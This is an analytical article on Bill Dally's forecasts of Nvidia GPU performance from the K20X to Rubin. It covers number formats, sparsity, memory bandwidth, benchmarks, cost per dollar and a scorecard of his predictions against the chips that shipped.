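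Most of the thousandfold gain between the K20X and the H100 came from something other than extra transistors. The V100 had three times the transistors of the K20X but 32 times its peak speed, thanks to FP16 and tensor cores. The transistor count rose 11-fold between the K20X and the H100, and even if all of that is credited to Moore's law, a factor of about 90 remains. Dally could also argue that extra transistors add little once a chip has reached its power limit, but Nvidia raised that limit from one chip to the next. A fair estimate of the gain from better manufacturing processes is between Dally's factor of 2.5 and the 11-fold rise in transistors, and the tensor cores would not have fitted on the chip without those better processes.

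### Memory bandwidth and the speed of writing text

Peak arithmetic has grown far faster than memory bandwidth, which rose 13-fold from the K20X to the H100 and 31-fold from the K20X to the B200. Dally explained in Singapore that the phase of a language model's work determines which of the two limits its speed. Arithmetic is the limit during prefill, when the model processes the user's input and can use each weight for thousands of tokens at once. When the model generates an answer for a single user, in the decode phase, memory bandwidth limits the speed.

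In FP32, the weights of a hypothetical one-billion-weight model take up 4 GB. A K20X can read them 63 times a second, so it can't produce more than 63 tokens a second. In FP8 they take up 1 GB, and an H100 can read them 3,350 times a second. That raises the limit 54-fold, with a factor of 13.4 from bandwidth and 4 from the shorter numbers. In this phase, shorter numbers help only in proportion to how much they shrink the weights. In NVFP4, at 4.5 bits per weight, the B200's limit is about 13,800 tokens a second, 220 times the K20X's, whereas Dally's chart shows a 5,000-fold gain.

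Serving many users at once recovers some of the difference, because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. But keeping the arithmetic units busy takes more users than it used to, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Counting only the weights, it takes about 32 users on the K20X and about 300 on the H100 and B200 (calculated from the dense peaks and bandwidths above). The chip must also fetch each user's cache of earlier text separately. An operator who wants to use much of the chip's peak speed therefore has to accept slower answers for each user.

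### Measured speedups

No benchmarks follow real models over the whole decade, since a K20X has only 6 GB of memory and could not hold today's models. Measurements over shorter periods show that actual speed can grow more slowly or more quickly than peak speed.

MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies submit timed runs on set tasks. According to Dally's 2023 slides, servers with eight H100s in the Training v2.1 round were up to 6.7 times as fast as the first servers with eight A100s had been two and a half years earlier. Peak speed had risen only 3.2-fold. Software explains much of the difference, since newer software alone made the old A100s up to 2.5 times as fast as they had been at first. Both figures are the best results among tasks that ranged from image recognition to the language model BERT. Dally's chart includes none of these software gains, so in this respect it understates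 the speedup customers got.

InferenceX, a benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measures text generation. Nvidia's H100 page quotes its April 2026 results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An H100 running the vLLM software cost about $0.09 per million tokens at 66 tokens a second for each user. A B200 running Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM cost about $0.02 at 55 tokens a second. Nvidia describes this as roughly 4.5 times cheaper, but both prices are rounded to the nearest cent, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.3. The B200 also ran different software and served each user a little more slowly, and Nvidia doesn't state the number format for either chip. The comparison is good evidence that a B200 set up by its maker is several times cheaper per token, but it is a poor guide to how much of the saving comes from the chip.

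Nvidia's larger multiples need even more care. Tirumala and Wong projected that the GB200 would run GPT-3 six times as fast per GPU as the H100, and a model with 1.8 trillion parameters 30 times as fast. The larger model needs many GPUs working together, and the comparison set 36 Blackwell GPUs on Nvidia's fast internal links against H100 servers joined by a slower network, so the projected 30-fold gain is for the whole system.

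### Cost

A faster chip gives a buyer with a fixed budget no more computing power if its price rises in proportion to its speed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2022 that the operations per second a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, performance per dollar grows 16-fold in a decade, compared with a thousandfold if it doubled every year. Their data end before the H100 and cover GPUs in general, not only those built for AI.

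The newest chips also cost more to run. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 draws about 1.7 kilowatts in total, compared with 1 kilowatt for the chip alone, and costs much more per hour than the H100 generation. It thinks performance per dollar determines whether an upgrade is worthwhile.

### When lower precision is a real gain

The best defence of Dally's claim is that customers want good answers, whatever number format produces them. If someone ran a network in FP32 in 2012 and gets equally good answers from FP8 today, they have gained the full benefit of the shorter format, and the FP8 operations should count as much as the FP32 ones. On this view, the fair figure for the H100 is the dense 8-bit gain of about 500-fold, for work that keeps the arithmetic units busy.

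Accuracy tests support that view even at four bits. Tirumala and Wong tested two of Nvidia's language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 15-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 in a 16-bit format and 64.5 in FP4, and the 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 in both. Nvidia's later tests of NVFP4 found losses of a percentage point or less. SemiAnalysis reports that makers of leading open models now release FP4 versions with nearly double the throughput of FP8 and indistinguishable accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, but the FP4 releases by other companies are evidence that Nvidia doesn't control.

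The gain from sparsity is harder to count as like for like. Nvidia reported almost no loss of accuracy across dozens of pruned networks in 2020, but the customer has to do the pruning and retraining. SemiAnalysis gives only dense peaks for the B200. According to the National Academies, Dally said at the 2024 workshop that building effective GPU hardware for sparse matrices needed more research. On the B300, Nvidia raised the dense FP4 peak by half but left the sparse peak unchanged, so pruning now raises the quoted speed by a third instead of doubling it.

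The defence also covers only work that can use low-precision numbers. Many scientific simulations need FP64 (64-bit floating point), which Nvidia designed the K20X to handle. That 2012 chip had an FP64 peak of 1.31 TFLOPS. The H100 reaches 67 TFLOPS on its tensor cores, but the B200 reaches only 37 and the B300 only 1.25, less than the K20X.

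## How did his forecasts compare with the chips that followed?

Dally's 2009 forecasts of raw arithmetic speed were nearly three times too high. In 2020 he expected AI chip performance to double every year. By his own way of counting, it did so until 2024 but has since fallen behind that forecast.

| Date | Forecast | What shipped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | By 2015: 11 nm, about 5,000 cores, 20 TFLOPS | 2015: 28 nm, 6.84 TFLOPS; 5,120 cores in 2017; 19.5 TFLOPS in 2020 | Two to five years late |
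| 2009 | By 2017, at 300 W: 40 TFLOPS in FP32, 13 in FP64, 128 GB, 2 TB/s | V100, at 300 W: 15 and 7.5 TFLOPS, 16 GB, 0.9 TB/s | Too high on every count |
| 2010 | Over 3x every three years at the same power | FP32 per watt: 12x by 2017 (13x forecast), 22x by 2022 (81x forecast) | About right until 2017; since then, only with 16-bit numbers |
| 2015 | An exaflop computer at 20 MW by 2023 | Frontier, 2022: 1.1 exaflops at 21 MW | Right, but with AMD's GPUs |
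| 2020 | AI performance doubles every year | By Dally's count, 16x by 2024 and 40x by 2026 | On pace until 2024, then behind |
| 2020 | 100 TOPS per watt, from a simulated design | Test chip: up to 95.6; Rubin: 15 | Nearly reached, but only in the laboratory |
| 2023 | Vector scaling, logarithmic numbers, sparse activations, sparser weights | Vector scaling in 2024, sparse activations in 2026 | Two of four so far |
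| 2024 | 10x more hardware efficiency, no date | Rubin: 1.5x to 2.1x | Open |
| 2026 | Performance doubles every GPU generation | Rubin: 3.5x in FP4, 1.6x in FP16 | Open |
| 2026 | Formats well below four bits | Rubin: 3-bit codes for stored weights | Partly met |
| 2026 | 2,500 to 5,000 tokens a second per user | Rubin: 350 in early tests | Open |

### Forecasts for 2015 and 2017

In 2009, Dally told EE Times that by 2015 Nvidia would have GPUs made on an 11 nm process, with roughly 5,000 cores and 20 TFLOPS, as VizWorld reported. The M40 of 2015 was still a 28 nm chip, like the K20X three years earlier, and reached 6.84 TFLOPS. The V100 reached the forecast core count in 2017, with 5,120 cores on a 12 nm process (a refinement of 16 nm), according to Dally (2018), in *Scaling of Machine Learning*. The A100 came close to the forecast speed in 2020, with 19.5 TFLOPS in FP32. The P100 had passed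 20 TFLOPS in 2016, but only in FP16, and a TFLOPS figure given in 2009 is unlikely to have meant FP16.

That November, Dally (2009) sketched "An NVIDIA ExaScale Machine in 2017" in *The Future of GPU Computing*, presented at the SC09 supercomputing conference. Each node would be a single chip with 2,400 GPU cores and 16 CPUs. It would have 128 GB of memory with 2 TB/s of bandwidth and deliver 40 TFLOPS in FP32 and 13 in FP64. The whole node, including the memory and power supply, would run on 300 watts. A footnote called this a projection based on Moore's law and not a committed roadmap, so it is fairer to treat it as a record of what Dally thought possible than as a product promise.

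The V100 of 2017 also drew 300 watts, but it had 37% of the projected FP32 speed, 58% of the FP64 speed, 45% of the bandwidth and an eighth of the memory. Clock speed accounts for more of the FP32 gap than the number of arithmetic units does. At two operations per cycle, the slide's 7,200 units would have needed a 2.8 GHz clock to reach 40 TFLOPS, while the V100's 5,120 units ran at about 1.5 GHz. The forecast for 2015 also relied on too high a clock speed, since 5,000 cores can reach 20 TFLOPS only at 2 GHz. Dally knew that chips had hit a power limit, but he still expected each operation to use little enough energy for thousands of units to run fast.

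The H100 exceeded the projected speeds and bandwidth in 2022, but it drew 700 watts. In FP32 it delivered 96 GFLOPS per watt, compared with the 133 projected for 2017. The slide did not account for tensor cores, which let the V100 reach about 120 TFLOPS on 16-bit inputs, three times the projected FP32 speed. Nvidia fell well short of the general-purpose chip Dally had projected but exceeded his projection on matrix multiplication, the operation that turned out to matter most for AI.

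Jensen Huang's forecast from the same year sounds far bolder. He told the Hot Chips audience that GPU computing would improve 570-fold in six years while CPUs improved threefold, according to Parrish, in *Nvidia Predicts 570X GPU Performance Increase*. Nvidia's chips of the time did about 1 TFLOPS, so as a forecast of chip speed this would have meant 570 TFLOPS by 2015, 28 times what Dally expected. But Huang was probably counting something else. The arithmetic fits a single 50-fold gain from moving a program from a CPU to a GPU, followed by growth of 50% a year:

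50 × 1.5⁶ = 570

The CPU figure fits growth of 20% a year (1.2⁶ = 3). A 50-fold gain from switching was plausible, since the examples on Dally's SC09 slides range from 17-fold to 149-fold. On this reading, Huang expected GPUs themselves to become about 11 times as fast by 2015. They became about seven times as fast, so he was also too optimistic, but by much less than the headline suggests.

### The 2010 column

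Dally's claim that GPUs could more than triple their performance every three years at the same total power has held up better. Nvidia's 2010 Fermi card for scientific computing, the Tesla C2050, peaked at 1.03 TFLOPS in FP32 at 238 watts. The table shows how far later chips improved on its performance per watt, calculated from peak speeds and maximum power.

| Gain per watt over the C2050 | K20X, 2012 | V100, 2017 | H100, 2022 | Rubin, 2026 |
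|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's minimum pace | 2.1x | 13x | 81x | 350x |
| FP32 | 3.9x | 12x | 22x | 13x |
| Dense FP16 | – | 96x | 327x | 402x |

Dally's forecast was nearly exact for FP32 for seven years. Then Nvidia began devoting most of its new transistors to tensor cores, and FP32 efficiency in its flagship AI chips fell behind the forecast. For work that could use 16-bit numbers, efficiency exceeded the forecast and was still slightly ahead of it in 2026. However, Dally predicted that the gain would come from more cores, and he didn't mention shorter numbers or matrix instructions in his column.

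### The exascale target

Six years later, at the same conference, Dally's *The Path to Exascale Computing* described how to get from the supercomputers of 2013, which ran at 20 PFLOPS and 2 GFLOPS per watt, to an exaflop (1,000 PFLOPS) in 2023. The 2023 machine would use 20 megawatts, for an efficiency of 50 GFLOPS per watt. These figures are for FP64, so the gains could not come from shorter number formats.

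He showed that the arithmetic itself would not take too much power. A 16 nm chip with 10,000 FP64 units would do 20 TFLOPS at 200 watts, and 50,000 such chips would reach an exaflop at 10 megawatts. The problem was the overhead, which he put at 980 picojoules for every 20 used in the calculation on a conventional high-performance CPU. He wanted to bring it down to 20. On one slide, he wrote that designers had to cut energy tenfold "when process gives 2x". In another lecture, *The Challenge of Future High-Performance Computing*, he expected better manufacturing to supply only a factor of 4 out of the 100 that exascale required.

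The intermediate step, 150 to 300 PFLOPS in 2017, came a little late. Summit, built with V100s, opened in June 2018 with a peak of 200 PFLOPS and an efficiency of about 14 GFLOPS per watt, the bottom of his range. The final step, an exaflop, came early. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran the standard Linpack benchmark at 1.1 exaflops on about 21 megawatts, or 52 GFLOPS per watt. Dally's stated goal was stricter, an exaflop sustained "on problems of interest", and Linpack is unusually favourable. This was still his most accurate long-range forecast. Frontier's GPUs came from AMD, so the result supports his view of the technology more than his plans for Nvidia.

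### A doubling every year, 2020 to 2026

When Dally said in 2020 that he expected Huang's law to continue, Nvidia's best chip was the A100, on sale since May. Rubin, three generations later, was due to reach customers in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, and NVIDIA's product page now lists it as "Available Now". From May 2020 to autumn 2026 is about 6.4 years, and doubling every year for that long would give an 84-fold gain (2^6.4).

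The table lists peak speeds in TFLOPS or TOPS. The B200 column uses the faster version in the GB200 module, as Dally's chart does. "Dally's count" uses 8-bit numbers up to the H100 and FP4 afterwards, with sparsity. The last two columns are calculated.

| | A100, 2020 | H100, 2022 | B200, 2024 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | Rubin, 2026 | Gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's count | 1,248 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 40x | 1.78x |
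| Same formats, dense | 624 | 1,979 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 56x | 1.88x |
| 8-bit, dense | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 28x | 1.68x |
| FP16, dense | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 13x | 1.49x |
| FP16, dense, per die | 312 | 990 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 6.4x | 1.34x |

By Dally's count, speed rose 16-fold between 2020 and 2024, doubling every year. It then rose only 2.5-fold in two years, leaving Rubin about one doubling short of that pace. Excluding the gains from shorter number formats and second dies, speed grew 1.34-fold a year, slightly below the 1.41-fold of Moore's law.

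The fivefold jump from the H100 to the B200 shows how much depends on the way of counting. Going from FP8 to FP4 doubled the figure and the second die doubled it again, which leaves

5 / (2 × 2) = 1.25

or a 25% gain per die in the same format over two years. Nvidia can add a third or fourth die, at a cost in silicon and power, but each further halving of the format is harder to achieve without losing accuracy.

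Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of Blackwell sold as the B300, added nothing by Dally's count, since only its dense FP4 speed rose.

Rubin is a stronger case for Dally. It has two large dies, like the B200, and its dense FP4 speed is 3.5 times as high in the same format. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report, trace this to 224 streaming multiprocessors instead of 160, tensor cores twice as wide, and a clock 25% faster:

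1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

Nvidia widened the tensor cores only for FP8 and FP4. FP16 speed rose 1.6-fold, as did the number of transistors, from 208 billion to 336 billion. Power rose from 1,000–1,400 watts for Blackwell to as much as 2,300 watts, so dense FP4 speed per watt rose between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

Rubin's advertised 50 PFLOPS assumes sparsity. SemiAnalysis took it for a dense figure in an early analysis, but Nvidia now labels it "sparse" and gives 35 PFLOPS for dense work. Accounts differ on how the chip reaches the higher figure. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described hardware that finds zeros in the data as it arrives and skips them, leaving every other value intact, so the speedup would depend on how many zeros a model produces. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a later Nvidia talk, describes a 2:4 pattern that also skips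 values close to zero, which discards some information. Operators switch it on with a software setting, and Nvidia says that most models need no retraining. Nvidia's slides showed accuracy close to that of dense runs, but 35 PFLOPS is the safer figure until outsiders have tested this.

In early measurements, Rubin's gain was near the middle of these figures. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared the cloud company CoreWeave's results from a pre-production Rubin rack with their own tests of Blackwell Ultra. On the language model DeepSeek R1, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200. Nvidia's tenfold claim compares Rubin with an older Blackwell chip running 2025 software.

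In 2020, Dally underestimated how much faster electrical links could get. Merritt reported him saying that Nvidia could see a way of doubling the speed of NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, "and maybe doubling it again" before electrical signals reached their limit. He expected optical links to replace them after that. The A100's NVLink carried 600 GB/s and Rubin's carries 3 TB/s, five times as much, and the links inside the rack are still copper.

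### Ideas from the laboratory

In the same keynote, Dally described an AI accelerator that had reached 100 TOPS per watt in a simulation, over ten times the efficiency of commercial chips. Nvidia Research then built a test chip on a 5 nm process. The title of the paper on the chip gives a range of 17 to 95.6 TOPS per watt. According to Merritt, in *Wide Horizons*, Dally told Hot Chips in 2023 that the chip had come close to 100.

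According to Dally's 2024 slides, the chip reached 95.6 with 4-bit inputs, half of them zeros, at 0.46 volts. At that voltage, the lowest at which the chip works, its clock can run at only about 152 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at the highest voltage. At the slower speed, an operator would need nearly 12 times as many of these circuits to do the same work in the same time. The chip measures 0.153 square millimetres, too small to hold the memory system and network links that a GPU has to power.

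Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 15 TOPS per watt (35,000 TOPS / 2,300 W), or 22 with sparsity. That is far above the A100's 1.6 in dense INT8, but below the test chip's range without sparsity. According to the National Academies' *Efficiency Through Technology Advancement* (2025), Dally gave 100 TOPS per watt in his 2024 talk as the efficiency of next-generation technology. If that meant the next GPU, his figure was too high by a factor of at least four.

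Some of the techniques did reach products. The test chip used vector scaling, which Nvidia put into Blackwell as part of NVFP4. At Hot Chips 2023, Dally also said, "We're not done with sparsity", and called for sparser weights and for "something with activations", the intermediate values that pass between a network's layers. Rubin adds sparsity to activations. According to Nvidia, after comparing each token with the others, the chip can keep two of every four scores and skip the rest in the following steps. This pruning happens while the model runs, so the customer doesn't have to retrain the model. Nvidia's published specifications don't include weights sparser than 2:4.

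Logarithmic numbers, which Nvidia detailed in a 2021 patent, have not either. This format stores a number as a power of two with a fractional exponent. Multiplying two numbers only requires adding their exponents: 2^(3/8) × 2^(7/8) = 2^(10/8). Addition is harder because the chip has to convert the numbers to ordinary form first. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally explained how to postpone the conversion. With exponents in steps of one-eighth, the chip sorts the products into eight groups by the fractional part of the exponent and adds up each group separately. It then multiplies each of the eight sums by its own constant, such as 2^(1/8), and adds the results. A neural network may add up tens of thousands of products at a time, so eight conversions at the end add almost no work.

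Logarithmic formats are only slightly more accurate than floating-point ones. Dally put the largest rounding error at 9% for a short logarithmic format and 13% for a similar floating-point one. He conceded that the idea had not been "hugely commercially successful", since floating point is almost as good and engineers already know it.

### Forecasts still open

Dally's slides for the November 2024 workshop end with a forecast that hardware efficiency will improve another tenfold, through better sparsity, number representation and data movement. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. He gave no date for either forecast, so neither can be proved wrong. If efficiency doubled with each two-year generation, the tenfold hardware gain would take nearly seven years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings).

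In the discussion that followed, he was less hopeful about number formats. According to the National Academies, he said most of the gains from formats and complex instructions had already been made, expected the next gains to come from sparsity, and thought smaller transistors were unlikely to help. Rubin only partly fits this forecast. Its increase from 35 to 50 PFLOPS came from sparsity, but the larger increase, from 10 to 35, came from more and wider tensor cores and a faster clock, on a new 3 nm process.

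By May 2026 he saw more room in number formats. The move from FP32 to FP16 had been easy and the one beyond FP4 would be harder, he said in Singapore, but "you can go quite a bit less than four bits". He even pointed to coding methods that average less than one bit per symbol. Two months later, Ibarra and colleagues described a Rubin feature that does some of this. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit code that picks one of eight FP8 values from a small table, and 512 weights share a table. The storage comes to

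3 + (8 × 8) / 512 = 3.125 bits per weight

compared with 4.5 for NVFP4. Dally and Song Han had proposed tables of this kind about ten years earlier. The chip still multiplies in FP8, so the feature reduces memory traffic without raising peak speed. When memory bandwidth is the limit, it could make text generation up to 1.44 times as fast (4.5 / 3.125). Dally was hardly guessing here, since he knew Nvidia's plans.

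Dally's target for the speed of answers is much further away. He said that Blackwell delivered about 250 tokens a second to each user and that Nvidia aspired to 2,500 or 5,000, which requires much higher effective memory bandwidth and faster communication between GPUs. In CoreWeave's tests, Rubin reached 350 tokens a second, compared with a maximum of 300 for Blackwell Ultra. The 2,500 and 5,000 targets are about seven and fourteen times Rubin's speed. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, less than the 22 TB/s that Nvidia was quoting in July. That is only 2.4 times the B200's, so bandwidth alone will not close the gap.

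The most important change in Dally's outlook is the growth rate he expects. In 2020 he expected AI performance to double every year. In Singapore, an audience member doubted that the next ten years could bring another ten-million-fold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Dally replied that "if we can keep doubling our performance every GPU generation, we'll still get there". Nvidia's main generations have arrived every two years, in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, so a doubling per generation is only the pace of Moore's law, or 32-fold in a decade.

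According to Dally, the last ten-million-fold increase combined a 5,000-fold gain per GPU with about 2,000 times as many GPUs. With a 32-fold gain per GPU, another increase of that size would require over 300,000 times as many GPUs.
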